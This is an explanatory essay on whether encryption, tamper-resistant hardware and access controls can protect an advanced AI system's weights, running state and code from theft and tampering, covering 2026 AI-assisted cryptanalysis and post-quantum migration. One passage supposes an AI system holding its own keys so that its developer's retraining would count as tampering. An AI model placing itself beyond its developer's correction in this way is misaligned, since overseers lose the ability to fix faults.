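# Whether cryptography and physical security can protect an advanced AI system from theft and tampering

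## What is being protected, from whom, and the argument that it can be

An AI system like those OpenAI, Anthropic or Google sell is physically a set of files on disks and a computation that uses them. The computation runs on chips in a data centre. Anyone who reaches the files or the computation can in principle copy, read or change them, as with any other software. Most of the tools for preventing this come from older fields: cryptography, tamper-resistant hardware, guarded buildings, and rules about who may log in to what. A common view is that these tools, applied carefully enough, would keep even a very advanced system out of an outsider's reach. Whether this is plausible depends partly on what the outsider wants, because the parts of an AI system differ enormously in size and in how many people have to handle them.

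### The parts and their sizes

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they encode its abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from an American policy research organisation, focuses on them because they are the product of everything expensive in developing a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who steals the weights avoids that cost, but still needs enough computing power to run the model and its architecture (the plan of how the numbers fit together), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or part of one.

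Weights are also large. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters whose Chinese developer publishes the weights, is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Sending a file that size takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit a second. RAND treats size as an advantage for the defender because large transfers are easier to spot or block. That seems right for a monitored network connection, but less so for a portable drive small enough to fit in a pocket.

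Running state is the data that exists only while the model is running. Most of it is usually the conversation cache (or KV cache). For every token in a conversation, the model stores two lists of numbers in each attention layer so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text to produce the next token. The cache therefore grows in proportion to the length of the conversation. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) puts it at roughly 40 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte) for a 128,000-token conversation with a 70-billion-parameter model, and at over 300 GiB for a million tokens. Newer designs need much less. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin,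 2026) estimates about 24 GiB for Kimi K3 at a million tokens, though two of the model's dimensions had to be assumed. If the estimate is right, the running state of a conversation that long is about a sixtieth the size of the model's weights.

This state used to vanish when the model finished its answer. Li and colleagues describe how operators now keep caches, move them between machines and reuse them across requests, often in systems that do not specify how to isolate one user's cache from another's. For long-term memory, *KV-LTM* (2026) calculates that a year's use of a personal assistant, at 30,000 tokens a day, would fill about 0.77 terabytes if kept as cache for a model of DeepSeek-V3's type. The same eleven million tokens take up roughly 50 megabytes as plain text, which the gigabit line carries in under half a second. A thief who mainly wanted what the user told the assistant would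 therefore take the text.

Code and know-how are smaller still. RAND points out that an engineer can walk out with a model's architecture in his head. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examined the techniques that make training work, which range from a trick that takes a few sentences to explain to pipelines of tens of thousands of lines of code. It found no strong link between an insight's value and the difficulty of stealing it. Participants in the report's workshop thought that something as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, whereas a stolen insight helps him build better models of his own, if he has the chips and the staff. Encryption can't protect an idea that someone remembers,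 so the case for strong protection has to be about weights, running state and the code that runs them.

### Theft, alteration and the three conditions of data

Extraction means that an outsider obtains the weights, the running state or a close copy of either. Tampering means that an outsider changes the weights, the running state or the code. A stolen copy cannot be recalled. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. The owner of an altered model can restore it if somebody notices the change and a clean copy exists. Both RAND reports focus on theft, so their estimates of how hard a model is to protect leave out much of the tampering problem.

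Engineers traditionally sorted data into two conditions, at rest (stored) and in transit (on its way somewhere). Hallam-Baker (2022), in *Data in Use*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, proposed a third, data in use. He argued that a database that a program is constantly reading and modifying is not at rest in any helpful sense, and that protecting it takes a different approach. A commercial model's weights are normally in use. Customers expect an answer at any hour, so the weights stay loaded in the memory of running machines, and with ordinary encryption a chip has to decrypt them before it can use them in a calculation.

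### Four ideas from cryptography

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt data. With the standard cipher, AES, encrypted data looks like noise to anyone without the key. The key is only 16 or 32 bytes long, but even a 16-byte key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine trying a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. AES is also fast enough that encrypting a couple of terabytes is routine. The difficulty is getting the key to the right machine and to nobody else.

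Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on an AES key over a tapped line. Each computer makes a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. They exchange public values and each computes the same secret, which they then use as the AES key. Web browsers do this every time they open a secure page. The method depends on operations that are easy to do but hard to reverse, such as multiplying two large primes. A large enough quantum computer would reverse the most widely used ones, so cryptographers have built post-quantum schemes on other problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly.

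Hashes and signatures detect alteration, which encryption alone does not reliably prevent. With some older ways of using a cipher, an attacker can flip bits in a file he cannot read, and the damage survives decryption. A hash function reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint, often 32 bytes. Changing one weight among trillions produces an entirely different fingerprint, and a good hash function makes it infeasible to construct a second file with the same one. To sign a model, the developer computes its hash and processes the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the developer approved exactly this file. But if somebody corrupted the model before the developer signed it, the signature will still be valid.

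The last idea is a rule about what to keep secret. In 1883 the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote, in a treatise on military ciphers, that a cipher should remain secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. He reasoned that many people learn a design and an army cannot replace it overnight, but it can change a key quickly. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) traces the same dispute in current arguments over AI transparency, where the idea that hiding a system's workings protects it has returned. By Kerckhoffs's rule, security should not depend on hiding an architecture that a whole engineering department knows. The weights are secret, but they fit the rule less well than a key does, because a developer whose weights leak cannot replace them without paying for another training run.

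### Outsider to whom?

The discussion so far has concerned a company protecting its model from outside thieves. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* addresses the same problem. It presents a design in which only servers that can prove they are trustworthy can read certain encrypted data, and it lists the security of model weights as a main reason for building it. Anthropic developed the design with the security firm Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, which also describes using the same technology to keep users' data private.

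That second use puts the host outside the protected boundary, since a customer who sends medical records to a hosted model may worry less about outside thieves than about the host. Cohere's *Security Model*, documentation from a Canadian AI company, lists the parties who could ordinarily see a request: the firm supplying the machines, whoever runs the serving software, the model's maker and Cohere itself. The firm supplying the machines can normally read anything in their memory. Cohere's stated goal is that none of the four can read a customer's prompts or the responses. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that one boundary can protect both the weights and the queries. If the weights are readable only inside the protected area that also holds the queries, then stealing the weights means breaking the protection customers rely on. With this design, the provider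 cannot read the queries, and a subpoena cannot make it produce them.

*Secure homes for digital people*, a 2021 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, imagines a mind that runs as software on somebody else's hardware. The hardware's owner could copy it and run the copies in horrible conditions. Christiano wanted such a person to control its own surroundings and to be safe from unauthorised copying or rewinding, even if an adversary has its source code. He expected the cryptography to require a great deal of computation. A reader asked why the digital person should not keep physical control of its hardware, as people do with their bodies. The reply in the comments was that this is "plan A", and that in practice protection would come mostly from trust.

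All these cases use much the same tools but differ in who has the keys. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, written for people who deploy its protected chips, assigns access by role. A key-release authority sets the policy on which machines receive a key, and the developer of an application is not supposed to see the model provider's keys or the unencrypted weights. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes secrecy from the operator as a design goal of confidential virtual machines, the protected environments that cloud companies now rent out. Advocates of such arrangements do not always say much about the drawback, which is that an operator looking for misuse, or an inspector who wants to know what a machine is computing, cannot see inside either unless somebody built in access for them beforehand.

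Calling an AI system "secure" means little without specifying who holds the keys. In the extreme case, the system holds its own. Its developer is then an outsider, and retraining the system to correct a fault would count as tampering. The developer could still cut the power, since encryption can hide a computation from a machine's owner but cannot force the owner to keep it running. Whether anyone should want an AI system protected to that degree is a separate question from whether it is feasible.

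### The argument in seven premises

The claim that strong security would protect an advanced AI system depends on all of the following.

1. The ciphers hold. Nobody can decrypt the data or forge the signatures without the keys, for as long as the secrets matter.
2. Nothing secret is exposed while the system runs. Weights and running state stay unreadable in use, and they do not leak through side channels such as timing or power consumption.
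3. The machines and the site resist intrusion, whether over the network or through the door.
4. Authorised people and software are not turned. No engineer with access takes a bribe, and no trusted program starts working for somebody else.
5. The answers do not give the internals away. A customer cannot rebuild the model, or something close to it, from what it sends back.
6. Nothing was altered before protection began. The training data, the chips and the code were sound when the developer locked them down.
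7. Remaining flaws are fixed before they are used.

The argument needs all seven premises to hold, so doubts about them add up. Suppose each had a 90 percent chance of holding over some period, independently of the rest. All seven would then hold with probability 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. Making the ciphers certain would raise that only to 53 percent. These figures are illustrative, and the premises are not in fact independent. One bribed administrator can defeat several at once, and organisations that are careful about one thing tend to be careful about others. Even so, confidence in one premise is not enough to justify confidence in another. The chances also depend heavily on the adversary, so RAND grades protection from SL1, against amateurs, to SL5, against the most capable states.

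If the other premises fail, the last one partly compensates against tampering. Against extraction, it helps only if the repair comes before the theft, because patching a server does not recover weights that have already been stolen.

### Schneier's case

Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer whose *Applied Cryptography* was a standard text for programmers in the 1990s, has argued for more than two decades that ciphers are strong and nearly everything around them is weak. In *The Failure of Cryptography to Secure Modern Networks*, Schneier (2010) writes that adding one bit to a key takes the defender almost no effort and doubles the attacker's work. He contrasts this with computer security, where the advantage shifts back and forth between attackers and defenders and can change overnight. His example was the FBI's investigation of a suspected Mafia boss who encrypted his email with the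 program PGP. The agents put a device on his computer that recorded what he typed, and did not try to break PGP.

RAND lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including bribery, extortion, malicious USB devices, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. Only a handful involve defeating encryption. This suggests that much of the work of protecting weights falls outside the first premise, although a count of methods does not measure how often each would succeed.

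Schneier's more specific point is that encrypting stored data leaves the defender with just as many secrets, only smaller ones, because the defender must keep each file's key for as long as the file exists. Encrypting Kimi K3's weights would replace a 1.56-terabyte secret with a 32-byte one. People once memorized such keys, but a server that needs the data millions of times a day must have access to the key, and Schneier concluded that an intruder who controls the server gets both. He soon admitted that this went too far. In a correction to the blog version of the essay, *Data at Rest vs. Data in Motion* (2010), he accepted that encrypting a busy database does help if a separate device holds the key, because the thief then has to steal two things. He added that this is harder only "in a computer-security sense and not in a cryptography sense".

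The correction matters for AI because the protected servers described above try to keep the key apart from the data. A model server also has an advantage over Schneier's example, a shop's database of credit card numbers. The database has to return the actual numbers to be useful, whereas the server only has to return answers. RAND similarly observes that most staff work with weights does not require the freedom to read the whole file, so a company can give staff interfaces that resist copying. However, a company cannot cancel stolen weights the way a bank can cancel a stolen card number.

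In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (June 2026), Schneier returned to the 2010 essay and kept its conclusion that cryptography is necessary but not sufficient for security. He also wrote that AI was changing cybersecurity but not advancing cryptography. AI-made cryptographic results from 2026 put the claim about cryptography in doubt, but the claim about cybersecurity is hard to dispute. He wrote that AI has shown a superhuman ability "to find vulnerabilities in software and to write exploits". He thought a comparable ability to write patches was probably coming, and he did not claim to know whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage.

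## Whether the ciphers themselves will hold

The first premise is that nobody can decrypt the data or forge the signatures without the keys. It has the best record of the seven premises, and people outside cryptography tend to take it for granted. It became harder to take for granted in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. But an AI system uses several kinds of cipher for different jobs, and the news is much worse for some than for others.

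### Hardness that nobody has proved

Given enough time, anyone can break a cipher with a short key by trying every key. Cryptographers therefore design ciphers so that breaking them would take impractically long. They say that a scheme offers 128-bit security if the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ operations. But nobody has proved, for any cipher in ordinary use, that no better attack exists. A general proof of that kind, covering keys of every length, would also settle the P versus NP problem, which has been open since 1971 and asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

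Cryptographers can offer partial assurance for many public-key schemes by proving that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve a particular mathematical problem, one that many people have tried and failed to solve quickly. AES has no such proof. Confidence in it rests on 25 years of failed attacks since NIST, the American standards institute, adopted it in 2001.

Assumptions about hardness sometimes turn out to be false. In October 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption, roughly, that the time needed to decide whether a logical formula can be made true grows exponentially with the number of its variables. Researchers had built many other results on it. As Popular AI (2026) noted in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, the refutation does not establish that P equals NP. It does not speed anything up either. Szeider,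 in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number far larger than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. This refutation therefore does not make anyone's data less safe, though the refutation of another hardness assumption might.

One cipher, the one-time pad, needs no such assumption. It combines each bit of the message with a random key bit, which the sender uses once and then discards. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that even an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power learns only the message's length from the result, because every message of that length is equally consistent with it.

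A one-time pad needs a random key as long as the message, so encrypting Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would take a 1.56-terabyte key, which the developer would have to guard as carefully as the weights. A developer could keep the key in one building and the encrypted file in another, and a thief who took only one of them could not recover the model, even with future advances in mathematics. But the key and the file have to be combined on a machine before the model can run, and a commercial model runs all the time. The pad also does not stop an attacker from altering the weights by flipping bits in the encrypted file. In practice, everyone uses short keys and accepts the unproved assumptions that come with them.

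### Why a shortcut matters more than speed

The largest supercomputers perform roughly 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second. Even if one of them could test a key with every operation, it would need 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds to try all 3.4 × 10³⁸ values of a 128-bit key. That is about 10¹³ years, or several hundred times the age of the universe. A million such machines would still need about ten million years.

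Doubling a computer's speed halves the time a brute-force search takes, but adding one bit to the key cancels that gain. A mathematical shortcut can help the attacker far more because it reduces the exponent in the number of operations. If somebody found an attack on a 128-bit cipher that took 2⁶⁴ operations, a machine performing 10¹⁸ operations per second would finish in about 18 seconds. Matching that time by brute force would take about 18 billion billion such machines.

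Key lengths differ so much between schemes because of known shortcuts for breaking them. RSA, one of the oldest public-key schemes, depends on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large primes. Mathematicians have found fairly good ways of factoring, so an RSA key has to be about 3,072 bits long to match a 128-bit AES key. For elliptic curves, the other common family of public-key schemes, the number of steps in the best published attack is about the square root of the number of possible keys. A 256-bit curve therefore gives about 128-bit security, unless someone has a better, unpublished attack.

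These sums also assume that the secret is random. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the American computer scientist Scott Aaronson on a case from late November in which it was not. A cryptocurrency executive posted the hash of the title of a forthcoming Anthropic paper, so that he could later prove he had known about it. Somebody else then had AI models guess plausible titles until one title produced the same hash. The guessing worked because there were too few plausible titles, not because the hash function failed.

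### Quantum computers and lattices

Quantum computers are a threat because they make new shortcuts for breaking ciphers possible. In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor numbers, and solve the corresponding problem for elliptic curves, in time that grows only as a modest power of the key length, so longer keys would not help much. Nobody has built a large enough machine. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), a news report from the day of the first government warnings, cites experts who think quantum computers are still years from use outside research laboratories.

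AES would hold up much better against a quantum computer. The best known general quantum attack, which Lov Grover published in 1996, needs roughly the square root of the number of possible keys in steps. For a 128-bit key that is about 2⁶⁴ steps, and the machine would have to perform most of them one after another. At a million steps a second, the attack would take nearly 600,000 years. A 256-bit key raises the number of steps to about 2¹²⁸, so a developer worried about quantum computers can use the longer key.

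Public-key schemes need replacing outright. NIST's main replacements are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which makes signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient way to do it in several hundred, even with a quantum computer. The problem behind both standards amounts to solving a large set of linear equations in which every right-hand side is slightly wrong. The usual method of eliminating one unknown after another fails because the errors grow at every step.

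The designers kept the keys short by choosing grids with a repeating algebraic structure, so that a few numbers describe a large grid. An attacker might be able to use that structure too, though for years this worry looked mostly theoretical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, explains that the most practical attacks essentially ignore the structure and treat the grid as generic.

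### What Anthropic found in HAWK and AES

HAWK was another lattice scheme, used for signatures. In May 2026 NIST advanced it and eight other candidates to the third round of a competition for additional signature standards (NIST, 2026). According to the lecture slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), HAWK was fast, its signatures were only 555 bytes, and many cryptographers saw it as a successor to a scheme NIST had already chosen.

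On 28 July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, had developed with little human help. Researchers already knew that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would make an attack possible, but they did not know whether such a symmetry could be found efficiently. The model found one that two rounds of expert review over two years had missed. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The employee who supervised it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice specialist.

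For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of operations needed to recover a signing key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At a billion operations per second, recovery would take under five minutes instead of 585 years. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that HAWK-256 is only a test size, which the designers offered as a target for attacks. The versions meant for real use, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, also turned out to be much weaker than their designers had thought, but breaking them is still impractical. The attack does not work against the other candidates or against lattice schemes in general.

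The loss of security was still enough to end HAWK's candidacy in NIST's process. Restoring that security would mean doubling the key size, and short keys and signatures were much of the scheme's appeal. According to *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, HAWK ceased to be a candidate on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published. No deployed system used HAWK.

The second July result concerns AES. With a 128-bit key, the cipher scrambles each 16-byte block of data in ten rounds of the same steps. Cryptographers routinely attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much margin the full cipher has. Anthropic's model made the best attack of its type on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attacker would still have to get the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ (4 × 10³¹) blocks of the attacker's choosing, whereas Kimi K3's weights come to about 10¹¹ blocks.

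The attack does not reach the last three rounds. Even if the whole 800-fold gain applied to guessing keys for full AES-128, the supercomputer in the earlier calculation would need 13 billion years instead of ten trillion. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post from the following day, called the two findings very different in quality. The AES attack will not lead anyone to change software, whereas the other finding eliminated a candidate from consideration.

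Anthropic also described early results on two other ciphers, LEA and Serpent.

| Scheme | Version attacked | Earlier attack | New attack | Full-strength version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | HAWK-256, a test size | 2⁶⁴ operations | 2³⁸ operations | Weakened, still impractical to break |
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | 2¹⁰⁵ chosen blocks | 200 to 800 times faster | Not broken |
| LEA | 13 of 24 rounds | 2⁹⁸ pairs of blocks, 2⁸⁶ work | Under 2³⁰ blocks, under an hour on a desktop computer | Not broken |
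| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 rounds | Over 2⁷⁰ pairs of blocks, 2⁹⁰ decryptions | Practical | Not broken |

Anthropic's gains were less than tenfold on several other well-known designs, including the SHA-1 hash function and the Salsa20 cipher. On AES, the first runs ended with a report that there was nothing easy to find. After a researcher pushed the model to keep looking, it produced about a billion tokens of output to get the result above. A week of work by a strong model thus reduced the security of a weakened version of AES by at most ten bits. That is reassuring about the full cipher, but less so about what later models will find. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct.

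### The lattice papers

On 16 November, Anthropic sent a set of new lattice results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside cryptographers. Anthropic published the results on 30 November, and CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. The main result is a quantum algorithm that uses the repeating structure in lattices like those behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

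CIRG gives the running time of its algorithm, leaving out smaller factors, as n raised to the power poly(k) × log n, where n is the size of each structured block, k is the number of blocks, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If poly(k) were 1, then with n at 256, the value in both standards, and logarithms to base 2, the running time would be 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴. Doubling n would raise it only to 2⁸¹, whereas an exponential running time would go from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹²⁸. This slow growth alarmed cryptographers because it means that enlarging the blocks adds much less security than they had believed.

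But the exponent also includes a factor of poly(k), which is not 1. CIRG used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it would take. It concluded that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the two standards. The older attacks need far fewer operations, and even they are out of reach. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also reach their higher security levels by adding blocks while n stays fixed at 256, so the slow growth in n does not directly apply to them. Tsai quotes Aaronson as saying that the practical effect might depend strongly on whether somebody can improve the dependence on k.

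CIRG expects the attack to improve soon and says it is an open question whether the improvements will matter for the standards. Anthropic said the work had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, but it reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the special structure. CIRG counts that as meaningful evidence for the unstructured schemes. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices by ordinary computers, which build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and take only slightly less than exponential time. It advised continuing to move to the new standards, choosing their highest security levels where possible, and making individual schemes easy to replace. Ryan told people already using the new standards to do nothing for now, because hurriedly changing keys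 or ciphers is more likely to expose data than the new attack is.

### The December disclosures

The lattice papers cast some doubt on the replacement schemes. Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA (the American signals-intelligence agency), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director published a statement about the schemes they are supposed to replace. The agencies wrote that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use". They assessed that these discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

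The same day, the NSA separately urged the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It told them to find and remove several methods, including some widely used to protect websites, software updates and cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin point out that the agency did not say anyone had broken these methods, and that none of them is approved for such networks anyway. The NSA suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. Some of the urgency also predates the discoveries, since the agency's existing migration plan had a deadline of 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

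That night eight companies, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the two AI laboratories, jointly urged organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption as soon as possible. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects this statement and the reactions to it. British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but said it posed no immediate threat. Few details were available, and *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

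Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed the main facts on 5 December. Each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed, so a software update could not fix them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. A day later, in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) interpreted the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe is imminent.

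Neither the agencies nor the laboratories have named the affected schemes, so the widely repeated claim that 256-bit elliptic curves are the problem is an inference. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, whom Tsai quotes, thinks these curves are probably broken or significantly weaker than everyone believed, but that RSA and larger curves might still be usable for a while. He also argues that the attack must run on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would be a significant threat only if quantum hardware had also made great progress, and nobody has mentioned such progress.

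His second argument seems strong. The case against 256-bit curves in particular is weaker, because the NSA's list of methods to remove might have looked much the same without any discovery. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing, and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves needs replacing. The recommended move to post-quantum standards also suggests a problem with public-key schemes, because it replaces those schemes but leaves AES in place, and so would not fix a weakness in AES.

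How bad a weakness is matters at least as much as where it is. If a scheme's security dropped from 128 bits to 100, the supercomputer from the earlier calculation would still take about 40,000 years to break one key, though a cryptographer would call the scheme badly damaged. At 80 bits, the same machine would take two weeks. "No immediate threat" describes the first case much better than the second, but attacks tend to improve once people know where to look.

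The pace of these discoveries should also lower confidence in the premise. In July Anthropic wrote that the HAWK and AES attacks were the strongest it had found, and neither affected a system in use. If that account was complete, the company found a flaw in widely deployed cryptography within the next four months.

### Stored weights

Weights on a disk are normally encrypted with AES, and none of the results from 2026 threatens AES at full strength. Using 256-bit keys also gives a developer a large margin against quantum computers and moderate improvements in mathematical attacks.

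Developers rarely leave an AES key unprotected beside the file it decrypts. They usually encrypt that key with another key, which is called wrapping. If the outer key is also an AES key, kept in a separate protected device, then the secrecy of the stored weights depends mathematically on AES alone. If the developer instead wrapped the file's key with an elliptic-curve scheme, perhaps to send it to another data centre, then anyone who obtains both the file and the wrapped key can attack that scheme instead of AES. In either case, the company can truthfully say that it encrypts its weights with AES-256.

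### Stealing now and decrypting later

An attacker can steal an encrypted file now and keep it until he can decrypt it. The NSA warned in December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. To steal model weights this way, an attacker would need both the encrypted file and either a wrapped key or the messages in which two machines agreed on a key. If he has only the AES-encrypted file, a later break of elliptic curves or RSA would not help him decrypt it.

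The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the risk as an inequality. Let x be the number of years the data has to stay secret, y the number of years until its owner stops using the vulnerable scheme, and z the number of years until an attacker can break it. If x + y > z, an attacker could read some of the data while it still has to be secret. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum schemes in the first half of 2027, so y is about half a year. If a model's weights have to stay secret for three years, some of the files the companies send before they finish the move will be at risk if an attack becomes practical before about the middle of 2030.

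Three years is a guess, but the value of weights does fall quickly. A thief who decrypted the weights of GPT-4 today would have little use for them as a product, because anyone can download Kimi K3, a far more capable model, for free. A frontier model is valuable mainly because it is ahead of what everyone else has, and a thief who waits five years for a mathematical breakthrough will have missed that lead. Old weights may still contain private training data, and a dangerous ability is still dangerous when newer models share it. But later decryption seems a much smaller worry for weights than theft of a usable copy now.

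Running state, by contrast, can stay sensitive for decades. What somebody told an assistant about their health or their employer may still be damaging in thirty years, and as text it takes very little space to store. For the software person in Christiano's essay, whose memories need protecting, x (the time the data must stay secret) could be a lifetime. Few public-key schemes have survived that long, and the post-quantum ones are still new.

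A developer moving weights between a few of its own sites has better options than a website that serves strangers. It could send a 32-byte AES key by courier and use no public-key scheme for that link. It could also use a lattice scheme without the repeating structure, such as FrodoKEM. FrodoKEM's public keys take up roughly ten to twenty kilobytes, which matters to a busy website but hardly affects a 1.56-terabyte transfer. Customers' conversations are harder to protect with couriered keys, since sending a courier to every user is impractical.

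### Signatures on code and chips

Storing signed data to attack later does not work, because someone who learns to forge a signature in 2032 cannot go back and change the code that a server ran in 2027. This is one reason the new signature schemes have spread more slowly than ML-KEM, which Ryan says most browsers and web servers already support.

Hardware is the exception, because a chip that checks its start-up code before running it typically has a public key, or the hash of one, fixed in its silicon. If the matching signature scheme fails while the chip is in service, an attacker can sign altered code and the chip will accept it. The same failure could undermine attestation, the signed statement in which a chip identifies itself and its code. An AI developer that fills a data centre with such chips in 2026 will depend on their signature scheme for as long as it uses them. The NSA has warned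 that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could create lasting vulnerabilities and force costly replacement of hardware.

Signatures also control who can log in. Many administrators identify themselves to servers with elliptic-curve keys, often on the 256-bit curves that Valsorda suspects. If he is right and the weakness becomes practical to exploit, impersonating an administrator would be more useful to a thief than decrypting old recordings. The thief could log in to a machine where the weights are already decrypted, without having to break AES.

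A conservative choice for signing the weights and code is a signature scheme built only from hash functions, which would remain secure even if both lattice and elliptic-curve cryptography were broken. Two existing NIST standards specify such schemes. Signatures under one of them run from about 8 to 50 kilobytes, which is a nuisance for a website that sends signatures constantly but trivial for a developer who signs a new model every few months.

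### How fast the replacement is going

An executive order from June 2026 gives American federal agencies until 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement, until 2031 to do the same for signatures, and until 2035 to finish the migration. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own migrations to take several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. The faster schedule is a fairly strong sign of how seriously the people who know the details take them. It also means that parts of both companies' systems still depended on the older schemes in December 2026.

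Many organisations are making the change with hybrids, which CIRG recommends. Two computers agree on one secret with an older scheme and another with ML-KEM, then combine them into a single key, so that an eavesdropper has to break both. The most common hybrid on the web pairs ML-KEM with X25519, a 256-bit elliptic curve. Engineers added the curve in case ML-KEM, the newer lattice scheme, failed. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, X25519 offers much less protection than they thought, and those connections depend mostly on ML-KEM.

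## Keeping a model encrypted while it runs

Even an unbreakable cipher leaves a model exposed while it runs. AES encrypts the numbers 3 and 4 as two unrelated 16-byte strings that look like noise, and the sum of those strings decrypts to nonsense rather than 7. A server that relies on AES therefore has to decrypt the weights before using them, which exposes them to anyone who controls the machine. Premise 2 requires the weights and running state to stay unreadable in use. To meet that requirement with mathematics alone, the server needs a way to compute without decrypting them.

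Cryptographers have found three ways to keep a model encrypted while it runs, which differ mainly in who can read the result. With fully homomorphic encryption, a machine computes on encrypted data and produces an encrypted answer that only someone with the key can read. With secure multi-party computation, several parties each hold a share of the data that is meaningless alone. They compute by exchanging messages, and the data stays secret as long as they do not pool their shares. With program obfuscation, the developer rewrites the model as a program that anyone can run and whose answers anyone can read, but whose code is not supposed to reveal what is inside.

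### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

A toy scheme shows how homomorphic encryption works. Let the secret key be 1,000,003. To encrypt a number below 100, add a small random multiple of 100 and a large random multiple of the key. The number 3 might become 3 + 200 + 57 × 1,000,003 = 57,000,374, and 4 might become 4 + 100 + 83 × 1,000,003 = 83,000,353. A server without the key can add these and get 140,000,727. The key's owner divides that by the key, finds a remainder of 307, and reads the last two digits, 07. The server can also multiply the two encrypted numbers, and dividing their product by the key leaves a remainder of 203 × 104 = 21,112, which ends in 12.

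The multiples of 100 are noise, and without them an attacker could easily work out the key from a few encrypted numbers. But the noise grows with every operation, and fastest with multiplication. If the server multiplies the last result by the encrypted 3 again, the remainder should be 21,112 × 203 = 4,285,736, which is larger than the key. Dividing by the key leaves 285,724 instead, so the owner reads 24 rather than 36.

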